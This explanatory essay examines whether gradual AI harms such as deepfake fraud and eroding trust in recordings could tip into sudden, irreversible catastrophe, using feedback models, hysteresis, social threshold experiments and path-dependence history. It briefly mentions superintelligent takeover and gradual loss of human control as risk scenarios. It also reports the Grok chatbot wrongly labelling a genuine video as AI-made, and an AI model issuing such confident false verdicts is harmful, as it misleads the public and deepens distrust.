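# Tipping points in AI harm: whether gradual damage can become sudden and irreversible

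## The claim that gradual AI harm can turn into sudden catastrophe

Many of the harms people attribute to artificial intelligence grow with its use. For example, criminals who clone more voices defraud more families, and hospitals and banks that hand more work to the same few AI models stand to lose more when one of those models fails. Researchers disagree about whether the damage will stay in proportion to use. If it does, a society can recover by cutting back. But the damage might at some point begin to sustain itself, so that cutting back no longer helps.

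In climate science and ecology, a tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change sets off feedback within a system that moves it into a different state. Some writers on AI think that societies have tipping points too, and that crossing one could end in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

### One harm with two possible futures

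Faked recordings are a useful example because it is easy to imagine their harm either staying gradual or turning into a sudden catastrophe. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 gave a separate figure for AI-related scams for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 a complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Calls in which a criminal imitates the voice of a relative in trouble accounted for a little over $5 million of those losses, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*.

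The FBI thinks the true figures may be higher. Victims lost $8.6 billion to investment scams, but the bureau could confirm that AI was involved in only $632 million of that. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* interprets the gap as a sign that most victims cannot tell when a criminal has used AI. It could also mean that most investment scams still don't use AI.

Suppose that fakes continue to do harm in this way, with each one injuring only the people it deceives. Twice as many scams would then cost roughly twice as much money. If banks started to delay suspicious transfers, or if the software became harder to misuse, complaints and losses would both fall. This is use-proportional harm, which rises roughly in step with how much people use AI and falls when they use it less. It can be very large. A single year's count cannot establish that AI fraud behaves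 like this, but the count contains no evidence against it.

In the other future, the same fakes affect people they do not deceive. These people learn that recordings may be false, and some begin to doubt genuine ones.

Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, faced this problem in March 2026. Rumours of his death had started soon after Israel and the United States struck Tehran on 28 February, according to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026). On 12 March he appeared in a video about the war. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how a low-resolution still from the video soon spread online, and how a reply from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, said his right hand had six fingers and called this a sign of AI.

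His office answered with a video of him in a café. Sceptics objected that his coffee should have spilled and that a computer screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Another video showed him chatting with people outdoors, and sceptics said his ring vanished partway through. Both videos were genuine. PolitiFact (2026) matched the beams and shelves behind him to earlier footage of the same café, and the detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the café video. But doubters could point to a different detection tool, which had rated that video 96.9 percent AI-generated, as a reporter noted in the Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?*. Chowdhury describes a loop in which each new proof lowered Netanyahu's credibility.

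The same thing could happen to recordings in general. A witness whose genuine video persuades nobody has less reason to film the next event. A newspaper that pays people to verify footage gets less for its money, and in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) the researcher Alberto Fittarelli already remarks that checking everything is exhausting and that not everyone can afford it. So fewer people produce and check evidence, good recordings become scarcer, and doubt becomes more reasonable. For some years the damage might rise slowly and look much like damage proportional to use. After that it could keep growing even if nobody made another fake, because the doubt would no longer depend on a supply of fakes.

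Feedback separates the two futures. Reinforcing feedback occurs when an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, doubt can discourage people from doing the work that would have reduced it. With balancing feedback, an effect weakens its own cause, as when people see damage and repair it.

Fake footage that spread after riots in France prompted a correction in October 2026, an example of balancing feedback. In *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, Lee and Summers examined a clip of men hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower, which had drawn more than six million views on X. Meta's identification tool found traces of AI generation in it, and the two fact-checkers noticed that the people on the top platform were far too large. They also traced footage said to show French looters to a shop in Los Angeles in 2023, so AI did not cause all of the confusion. Nobody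 knows how many people who saw the Eiffel Tower clip also saw the correction.

Most real situations contain both kinds of loop. In the Netanyahu affair, every video drew new doubts, and every round of doubts drew new checking. Chowdhury's loop describes what people posted, and the people who post most about a hoax are a poor sample of the public. The description shows that the mechanism exists, but not that doubts grew faster than checking could resolve them.

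Research on social media offers similar evidence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reviews a study in which users who received approval for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. The paper also stresses that such spirals do not always escalate, since other experiences and social conditions can weaken them. Reinforcing loops are therefore common and often harmless. The worry about tipping points is that slow growth in AI use could strengthen a reinforcing loop, or weaken the loops that balance it, until the reinforcing loop dominates.

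### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says gradual AI harm could tip into catastrophe is making four claims: the harm feeds on itself, it changes abruptly, nobody can undo it, and it is catastrophic. The most famous stories about tipping points have all four features, which makes it easy to prove one and assume the rest. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against this in arguments about AI and extinction. They treat the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover as separate steps, and they insist that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path.

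Self-reinforcement, sudden change and irreversibility can each occur without the others. For example, a credit-card debt at 20 percent annual interest feeds on itself because the bank charges interest on unpaid interest, so $1,000 becomes $1,200 after one year and $1,440 after two. But the debt never jumps, and the borrower can end it by paying it off.

A change can be abrupt without feedback. Someone who plugs a kettle, a toaster and a heater into one circuit notices nothing until the last appliance trips the breaker. A small increase in load past a threshold had a large effect, but the load did not cause its own increase, so this is not a tipping point in the sense defined above. The change is also reversible, since unplugging the heater and resetting the breaker restores the power.

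A photograph in a sunny window fades a little each summer. No feedback loop drives the fading, and the picture isn't lost on any particular day, but if the owner has thrown away the negative, nobody can restore the colours.

Road traffic is an everyday example of catastrophe, killing more than a million people a year worldwide. These deaths do not cause further deaths, and the toll does not jump suddenly from one level to another. Countries that introduced seat belts and speed limits reduced their tolls, although the earlier deaths were irreversible.

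"Catastrophic" has its ordinary meaning there. Existential catastrophe is a stricter notion that includes permanence by definition, so anyone who predicts one needs evidence that the harm would be both catastrophic and irreversible. It need not be abrupt. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints: the death of all humans, a collapse that leaves survivors who can never restore a viable civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the course of civilisation. The loss of influence could come through gradual delegation, without any acute disaster and even amid prosperity. Extinction is much harder to bring about, because human populations live far apart in very different circumstances, and a financial collapse or a regional war, however terrible, leaves most of them alive.

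The four claims need different kinds of evidence when applied to faked recordings. To show that distrust reinforces itself, a researcher would have to find that doubt about genuine footage causes further doubt faster than fact-checkers and courts restore trust. Showing that the change is abrupt would require a record of public trust over time, with a sudden fall that no equally sudden rise in fakes explains. Showing that the loss is irreversible would require a serious and sustained attempt to restore trust that failed.

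Distrust of recordings could contribute to the end of civilisation only in combination with something else. Courts tried people for centuries before anyone could record anything. If the public believed no video at all, it would be in the same position in that respect as the public of 1850, when society functioned without video.

### Where the main positions stand

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the most developed argument that such harms could combine. Writers on existential risk have usually had a sudden event in mind, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, and the philosopher Toby Ord defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until a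 trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. On this view the trigger may be quite modest, because society is already fragile by the time it occurs.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan consider many of the same harms, including the erosion of social trust, pollution of the information ecosystem, concentration of power and mass surveillance. They expect these harms to arise from people and organisations using AI in their own interests, which amplifies society's existing instabilities. They judge such risks extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential".

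The two positions are closer than the word "existential" makes them look. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the risks they care about correspond roughly to Kasirzadeh's accumulative ones. They point out that Kasirzadeh relies more on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, but this is a difference of emphasis. Neither side needs a superintelligent machine to explain the damage. They disagree about whether a society that has already been badly damaged can still recover, or whether one more shock could make it collapse. Even very good evidence that AI is harming trust or jobs now does little to settle that disagreement.

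The term "accumulative" can mislead because papers use it differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, classes mass unemployment, enfeeblement (the loss of human abilities through reliance on machines), the erosion of knowledge, the concentration of power and the lock-in of values as accumulative systemic risks. Li and colleagues use the term for any risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's exchanges with AI. For example, someone whose assistant keeps confirming that their friends are untrustworthy may face such a risk, although each reply looks harmless on its own. Their definition doesn't require a collapse, so a study could confirm accumulative risk in their sense without providing evidence for or against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

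### What turns on the answer

When harm grows in proportion to use, people have time to learn from it. They can count the losses and try remedies, and when a remedy works, the losses fall. A slow response may let a great deal of harm build up, but people can still act. The FBI's new category for AI fraud is an early step in such a process.

A hidden threshold could disrupt that process at two points. Before the threshold, the damage may look too slight to justify a response. After it, undoing the last increase in use may not be enough. Some systems return to their old state only when the cause falls well below the level at which the shift began, a property known as hysteresis.

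Slow harms are also hard to see. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of any single event that would attract attention. An investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but a gradual shift in someone's confidence leaves no such record. Causes are also hard to untangle. If a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both. And an average across all users can hide a group that is doing badly. Li and colleagues add that the risk may be real despite these difficulties, which don't show that a threshold exists either. They also acknowledge that a later intervention can weaken a harmful pattern, so a harm that went unnoticed for years may still respond to treatment.

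If thresholds were common and invisible, the safe course would be to restrict AI before the damage showed. But in a May 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions imposed after harm has appeared, because the harm may never come or may take a form no one predicted. They prefer to build up society's resilience, its capacity to absorb and recover from harm. A government that mistook an ordinary rising harm for the approach to a tipping point would give up useful technology for little benefit, while one that failed to recognise a real tipping point might find that its remedies no longer worked. An estimate of where the threshold lies would help a government choose. Kasirzadeh suggests that historical trends, expert judgement and continual monitoring could inform such an estimate,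 but leaves the value itself to other work.

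## How a slow change produces an abrupt one

A reinforcing loop can increase a harm without ever pushing it past a threshold. Whether the harm crosses the threshold depends on the strength of the loop, which researchers measure by its feedback gain, g. The gain is the amount of further change that one unit of change causes in one pass around the loop.

### Feedback gain

Suppose a wave of fakes leads 100 people in a town to stop believing video, and every 100 doubters win over another 50. Those 50 win over 25, the 25 win over about 12, and so on, until the total settles at 200. If the gain, g, is the average number of people each doubter wins over, a direct effect of 1 grows to 1 + g + g² + g³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − g) as long as g is below 1. A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the direct effect, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1, every 100 doubters produce 100 more,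 and doubt keeps spreading after the fakes have stopped. Above 1, each round is larger than the one before.

When the gain is below 1, the harm may be very large, but it stays proportional to its cause. Even at a gain of 0.9, half as many fakes would have produced half as many doubters. To show that public distrust has a tipping point, a study would therefore have to show that the gain can reach 1, because a vicious circle can exist at lower gains.

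The climate is one of the few systems for which scientists have estimated gains. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, but warming also alters water vapour, clouds and sea ice. In *Target Atmospheric CO2*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2008) estimate the gain of these fast feedbacks at 0.5 to 0.6. A gain of 0.6 raises the warming to 3°C. The slow retreat of ice sheets adds 0.2 to the gain, which doubles the warming to 6°C. The ice-sheet loop is a third as strong as the fast ones combined, but it adds more degrees because it acts on a system that already amplifies change. Several modest loops can have a large effect together. By the same estimates, the total gain during the ice ages was about 0.9 or higher, and slight changes in the Earth's orbit produced large swings in climate.

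At g = 1 the formula gives an infinite answer, which no real system can match. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, trace the problem to the assumption that responses follow a straight line. This is a fair approximation for small changes, but the range where it works shrinks to nothing as the gain approaches 1. When they allowed the response to curve, the infinity disappeared. In their climate model, small disturbances then had large effects only at or near a tipping point.

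Gains also change as a system changes. Hansen and colleagues point out that melting ice cannot amplify warming once the ice is gone. Similarly, doubters eventually run out of people to persuade. A runaway change therefore tends to end in a new state. Explaining how this happens requires a model in which the gain depends on the state of the system.

### A threshold in one equation

Researchers often represent a system that can tip with a single equation, which Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021) use in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*:

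dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, r is the outside pressure on it, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. As an illustration, a low x could stand for a public that mostly trusts genuine recordings, a high x for one that mostly doubts them, and r for the pressure from fakes, though nobody has fitted the equation to public trust. The term x is a reinforcing feedback, which pushes the state further away from zero. The term −x³ is a balancing feedback, which pushes it back, weakly near zero and strongly far from it.

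The system can rest only where the three terms add up to zero. When r is 0, those points are x = −1, 0 and 1. If x is nudged from −1 to −0.9, its speed is −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, so it falls back to −1. If x is nudged from 0 to 0.1, its speed is +0.099, so it moves away towards 1. The states at −1 and 1 are therefore stable, like two valleys, and the state at 0 is unstable, like the ridge between them.

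As r rises slowly with the system in the lower valley, the valley and the ridge move toward each other. At r = 0.2 the valley is at −0.88 and the ridge at −0.21. At r = 0.38 they are at −0.63 and −0.52. They meet at about −0.58 when r reaches 0.385, and both vanish. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. The system then moves to the only resting place left, at about 1.15. Raising r from 0 to 0.38 shifts x by 0.37, while raising it another 0.01 shifts x by almost 1.8.

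The feedback gain explains why the jump comes at that point. When x moves by a small amount, the reinforcing term pushes it on by the same amount, and the balancing term pushes it back by 3x² times as much. The gain is the ratio of the first push to the second, 1/(3x²). It is a third at x = −1, about 0.84 at −0.63 and exactly 1 where the lower valley disappears. The pressure changes gradually throughout, moving the system little by little to the point where the loop can sustain itself.

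"Abrupt" here means large relative to the change in pressure, and the jump may still take a long time. With r at 0.39, x passes −0.58 at about 1/150 of the speed it reaches later. A society could cross such a threshold and see little change for a while, during which a quick reduction in pressure could still return it to its earlier state.

Once the system has settled in the upper state, lowering the pressure does not take it back along the same path:

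| Pressure r | State x while r rises | State x while r falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| −0.20 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

When the pressure returns to zero, x is still at 1. It drops to the lower state only when r falls below −0.385. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues, 2019) also describes this threshold. Between the two thresholds, the system can be in either state at the same pressure, and its history determines which. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. In the illustration, an end to fakes would not restore trust. That would take a push in the other direction, such as a method of verification that people found convincing. Such a push may be difficult, but hysteresis alone does not make it impossible.

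Tropical forests seem to behave like this. In observational studies that Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) review in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, forest gives way to savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savanna turns back into forest only when rainfall recovers to about 2,000. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) describe the feedback loops responsible in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*. Grass fuels fires that kill tree seedlings, while a closed canopy shades out the grass and suppresses fire. They add that researchers still dispute whether both states are stable under the same climate.

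The equation produces a tipping point only because its reinforcing term, x, is strong enough. If that term becomes bx, where b is the strength of the loop, the thresholds are ±√(4b³/27), a special case of the formula in *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* (2025). Halving b from 1 to 0.5 moves them from ±0.385 to ±0.136, so the range of pressures with two stable states shrinks to about a third. At b = 0 the range disappears, and x follows the pressure smoothly up and down. A claim that a harm has a tipping point is therefore a claim about the strength of its reinforcing loop.

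Real systems also face more than one pressure. Rocha and colleagues recommend thinking of the threshold as a line or surface of critical combinations of pressures instead of a single point. For example, the volume of fakes that a society could absorb might depend on how much it spends on checking them, so the threshold could not be given as a single volume.

### Slow pressure, sudden shocks and excessive speed

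The tipping described so far happens when a pressure slowly rises past a critical level. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) call this bifurcation-induced tipping and distinguish it from two other kinds, which can happen even if the pressure never passes a critical level.

In noise-induced tipping, a random shock pushes the system over the ridge. Ashwin and colleagues describe a simple climate model in which random weather alone can flip the planet between a warm and a cold state, typically after about 100,000 years. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) explains that slow pressure makes this kind of tipping more likely. In the equation above, a shock has to move x by 1.0 to tip the system when r is 0, by 0.45 when r is 0.3, and by 0.11 when r is 0.38. This makes precise Kasirzadeh's idea that a modest trigger could bring down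 a society that smaller harms have already weakened. It shows that the idea is coherent, but not that any society is in that position. A system near the fold also recovers more slowly from small shocks, which is a possible early warning signal, but a big enough shock can tip a system that hasn't shown this slowing.

Rate-induced tipping, the least intuitive kind, happens when outside conditions change too quickly for the system to keep up, although it would have stayed stable under any of those conditions had they arrived slowly. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate it with the equation dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, where λ is an outside condition rising at a steady speed v, and μ is a fixed positive number. For every fixed λ the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ, so no level of λ is dangerous in itself. But the stable state moves as λ rises, and the system lags behind it.

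The lag is easiest to see in y = x + λ, the system's position relative to the moving condition. If λ moves at speed v, then dy/dt = y² − μ + v, and the system can rest only where y² = μ − v. Take μ = 1. When λ stands still, the valley is at y = −1 and the ridge at y = 1. At a speed of 0.75, the system settles at −0.5, with the ridge at 0.5. At a speed of 1, the valley and ridge merge. At any higher speed, the system has no resting point and runs away.

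Courts might face this problem. Given ten years to revise their rules of evidence, they could perhaps cope with fake evidence of any quality, but they might fail if the fakes improved every few months. In that case, slowing the improvement would help even if the fakes eventually became just as good, while capping their number would not address the cause. The kinds of tipping can also combine, because a smaller shock is enough to tip a system that is already lagging behind.

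### A crowd in which one person matters

A single number x cannot represent a society very well, because people differ in how readily they follow others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model around these differences. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that would have to join first. People have thresholds because the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, and their thresholds differ because they vary in how much risk they will accept and how much they want to riot.

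Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. The two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in.

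The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second. He concludes that it is risky to infer what people are like from what a crowd does. Inferring what a crowd will do from what people are like is also risky. If researchers surveyed people's average willingness to believe video, they could not tell from the result whether the public was safe or on the edge of a cascade.

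If p is the share of people who have joined so far, the share in the next round is F(p), the proportion of people whose threshold is p or lower. The riot stops growing when F(p) equals p. In the original crowd, each rioter brings in exactly one more, so the feedback gain is 1 throughout, and a single gap in the sequence of thresholds is enough to stop the riot from growing.

Real crowds may be less sensitive to small differences than Granovetter's model implies. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revised the model so that people sometimes act at random, and found that a little randomness made the outcome less dependent on small differences between crowds, and so more predictable. This makes sense because a person with a threshold of 2 who joins early on a whim closes the gap that stopped Granovetter's second riot. The model's extreme sensitivity therefore comes partly from assuming that everyone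 follows their threshold exactly. Granovetter's simple version also lets nobody leave the riot, so although it explains how a group can change abruptly, it can't be used to tell whether the change would last.

### An experiment with committed minorities

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether real groups have such thresholds. The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both partners typed a name for a pictured face. The researchers paid them if the names matched and penalised them if not. Participants saw only their partner's choice and did not know the size of the group, but every group soon settled on one name.

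The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. Each of the five trials had one group with less than 25 percent confederates and one with 25 percent or more. In the groups below 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the final round. When confederates made up 25 to 27 percent of a group, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members adopted the name, and at 31 percent all of them did. The largest minority that failed to spread the new name was 21 percent of its group. In one trial, the group where the new name spread had just one more confederate than the group where it didn't.

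A participant earns the most by using whatever name recent partners have used. Someone who meets several confederates in a short time will therefore switch, and the next partner then meets one more person using the new name. These conversions multiply only if the group of confederates exceeds the critical size. In the experiment, converts went back to the old name when the group was smaller. Once the new name had spread, it would probably persist after the confederates left, since anyone who returned to the old one alone would lose money. This would be hysteresis, but the change would hardly be irreversible, because another determined minority could presumably change the name again.

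The researchers set the size of each minority, so the experiment is much better evidence of a threshold than a historical case in which norms changed quickly. But it had only ten groups, and people are unlikely to feel strongly about the name of a face in a picture. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal value. Their model gives a lower figure for people with shorter memories, and previous work suggested critical minorities of 10 to 40 percent. Krueger and colleagues note that the critical size also depends on who is connected to whom.

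A naming game also rewards players only for agreeing, which makes tipping more likely. But a juror or an investor judging evidence can gain from being right when most people are wrong. Some people therefore have a reason to resist a cascade of doubt, while the players in the experiment had no such reason.

### The dispute over "social tipping points"

American researchers first used the term "tipping point" for the share of black residents at which white residents started to leave a neighbourhood in large numbers. Their research, which Krueger and colleagues summarise, gives little reason to expect a fixed threshold. Early studies found no universal or predictable one. Later studies found thresholds that differed between cities and moved over time, and linked them to changing racial attitudes. Data for 1970 to 2010 suggest that the link with attitudes weakened while the availability of housing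 elsewhere became more important, so the mechanism behind the threshold may have changed too.

Climate researchers later took up the term, first for ice sheets and forests and then for desirable social changes such as the spread of electric cars. But Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that it oversimplifies both natural and human systems and conveys urgency without giving a useful basis for action. They also think it leads people to confuse temperature targets, which governments choose, with properties of the climate. According to the Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute, they found no evidence that its apocalyptic tone moves anyone to act. An editorial in *Nature* had warned in 2006 that the phrase could encourage fatalism.

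Critics also complain that researchers apply the term "tipping point" too freely to social change. Perera, Abaeiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* that the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit found most work on social tipping to be conceptual, because measurement takes substantial resources. Studies of rooftop solar panels show how far researchers usually get when they do measure it. In California, each new installation raises the probability of another by nearly one percentage point, according to research that Krueger and colleagues cite. This is good evidence of a reinforcing loop, but it does not establish that the loop's gain ever reaches 1.

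Defenders of the concept have two main replies. The first is that some thresholds can be measured. Rocha and colleagues answer the charge that tipping points are useless outside theory by citing the rainfall figures for forests and oxygen levels in coastal waters, where many fish die below 2 millilitres per litre. This is a fair answer for ecology but a weak one for societies, where the best measurement comes from a naming game. The second reply is to tighten the definition. Milkoreit and others compared 23 features that different fields had given the term and kept nonlinear change, reinforcing feedback and limited reversibility. A 2026 definition by Abrams and others requires feedback, a threshold and persistence.

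Adopting the stricter definitions means accepting much of the critics' case, because a good deal of the literature on social tipping would not meet them. Claims about AI can be tested against the same definitions. According to Perera and colleagues, guidelines for case studies now call for evidence of the feedback itself, because speed alone is weak evidence of tipping.

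## The difference between costly to reverse and irreversible

The stricter definitions of a tipping point require a change to persist. But a change can persist because nobody has tried to undo it, because undoing it costs too much, or because it cannot be undone, and people call all three irreversible. Regulators need a more exact meaning if they are to use the word. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), for example, makes potential irreversibility one of four criteria for judging whether an AI risk is systemic.

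The possibilities form a rough scale:

| Grade | Example | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible at once | A computer user changes the keyboard layout | A change of setting |
| Slow to reverse | Boats overfish a stock of herring | Years of restraint |
| Costly to reverse | Spain's railways use a different gauge from France's | Billions of dollars |
| Reversible only by a coordinated effort | A country drives on the left | Everyone switches on the same day |
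| Reversible in principle, but not by anyone with a motive | British railways carry coal in undersized wagons | New owners or new rules |
| Physically impossible to reverse | A species dies out | No known method works |

How hard a harm is to reverse depends on who tries to reverse it. A lone driver who switches to the other side of the road will crash, but the Swedish government moved all the country's traffic from the left to the right overnight in 1967. It also depends on the period considered. A forest that needs 150 years to grow back is lost to everyone who lives near it now, though not to their descendants. People may also disagree about what counts as reversal. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that a forest that regrows on farmland may look just like the original but differ from it ecologically.

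Here, a harm is irreversible if no feasible effort could undo it within a stated period. Anyone who calls a harm irreversible therefore has to specify who would try to undo it, with what resources and by when.

### Keyboards and competing technologies

Economists have argued for forty years about how strongly past events can commit people to a bad choice, and their favourite example is the QWERTY typewriter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asked why keyboards still use this layout, which grew out of an attempt to stop the keys of an early machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival makers soon offered layouts that David considers more sensible. He explains QWERTY's survival by path dependence, which means that remote and even accidental events can have a lasting influence on an outcome.

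In David's account, the decisive event was the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, because its first teachers used QWERTY. Three conditions favoured that layout. First, typists' skills were useful only on matching machines, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Second, there were economies of scale, since each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each new machine gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY. Third, the investment in training was hard to reverse, because retraining typists was expensive. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

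The first two conditions form a reinforcing feedback. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models such a feedback with two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. In one version, reproduced in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 with every ten. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at the time, so no one adopts B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those adopters had chosen it instead.

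Arthur's numbers also show that this kind of lock-in costs more to reverse the longer a government waits. Suppose the government pays newcomers just enough to make them choose B. If nobody has adopted A yet, it has to pay the first 20 people a total of about 63, and after that newcomers choose B without payment. If 90 people have already adopted A, it has to pay 50 newcomers a total of about 380. A payment of 10 a head would then achieve nothing, because the first newcomer would need 15. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, likewise concludes that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, while large ones can drive out the dominant one.

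The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people in real markets usually find a way to pay. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they point out that a company that owned technology B could sell it cheaply to early adopters and recover the money later. Buyers who expected many others to follow would choose B anyway. For example, Sony's Betamax video recorders had a two-year lead over VHS, but VHS tapes ran longer and buyers soon switched.

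Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the evidence about keyboards. David relied on a wartime US Navy study in which typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost within ten days. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), by Liebowitz and Margolis, reports that August Dvorak, who owned the patent, apparently ran the study himself. The study measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first test to its last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. In a more careful government experiment in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than a matched group who practised on QWERTY.

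Puffert still thinks that QWERTY is somewhat inferior, citing the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate of about 10 percent, but he accepts that switching would not be worthwhile. Computer users can now change the layout for free and need only retrain themselves, but few do. The keyboard is good evidence that an accident can have lasting effects, but not that people would be unable to escape a seriously harmful choice.

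Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of "path dependence". A past choice may persist and do no harm. It may turn out to be regrettable, although nobody could have known this at the time and changing it now would cost more than it is worth. Or it may be wasteful even though someone could feasibly have corrected it. They regard only the last as a market failure and say that nobody has documented a case. According to Puffert, defenders of path dependence reply that they were mostly interested in how history shapes outcomes, whether or not anyone could have corrected them.

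For AI harms, the most important case may be a regrettable choice that is no longer worth changing. A society that had made such a choice would be right to keep it, yet worse off than if it had chosen differently at the start. Liebowitz and Margolis also limit their optimism to markets, where someone can make money by ending a bad arrangement. They allow that bad political institutions may last a very long time, because nobody can buy out a despot with an enforceable contract.

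### What it took to end two old problems

Britain's coal wagons show that a harm can last when nobody has a reason to end it. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these "silly little bobtailed carriages" as a legacy that held back modernisation. According to Puffert, the historian Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent. But modernisation was unprofitable for the railways. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.

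After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and the old wagons soon went out of use. Replacing them had been technically possible for decades, but nationalisation changed who paid and who benefited. Liebowitz and Margolis had accepted an earlier study that found small wagons well suited to British conditions, but Scott later showed that few coal users benefited from small deliveries.

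Some places standardized their railway gauges quickly, while others took more than a century. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, but when long-distance traffic grew, the railway companies cooperated and soon adopted one standard. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for over half a century, until 1892, and India and Australia have only recently made much progress toward a single gauge. Spain has not converted because of the estimated cost of $5 billion. But its gauge has become more of a burden as its economy has become more integrated with the rest of Europe's, so conversion could one day be worth the money.

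Extinction is irreversible. As Liebowitz and Margolis remark, drivers who give up large engines when petrol is expensive can go back to them, but extinct turtles will not return when a shell becomes useful again. A language can be lost just as completely if its last speaker dies and no one has recorded it. Hebrew could be revived after many centuries without being an everyday spoken language because people had continued to read, write and pray in it. Whether a loss can be reversed therefore depends largely on whether the materials for rebuilding survive. Most human institutions leave behind laws, manuals and archives, so they are more like Hebrew than the turtle, although records don't capture everything a skilled person knows.

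### The value of keeping a choice open

If a decision may be hard to reverse, it can be worth delaying even when it looks like the better option. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a motorway through public forests around Paris.

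Suppose a safety agency is considering replacing its inspectors with AI, which would save $50 million in each of two five-year periods. By catching faults, the inspectors would provide $30 million of value in the first period. In the second, they would provide $120 million if the AI turns out to miss dangerous faults, and nothing if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the agency will know which is true by the end of the first period.

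If the agency must decide now, dismissal is worth 50 + 50 = $100 million. Keeping the inspectors is worth 30 plus half of 120, or $90 million, so dismissal looks better. But the agency could keep them for one period and then decide. It would get 30 in the first period, followed by 120 if it needed the inspectors and 50 if it did not. On average, that comes to 30 + 85 = $115 million.

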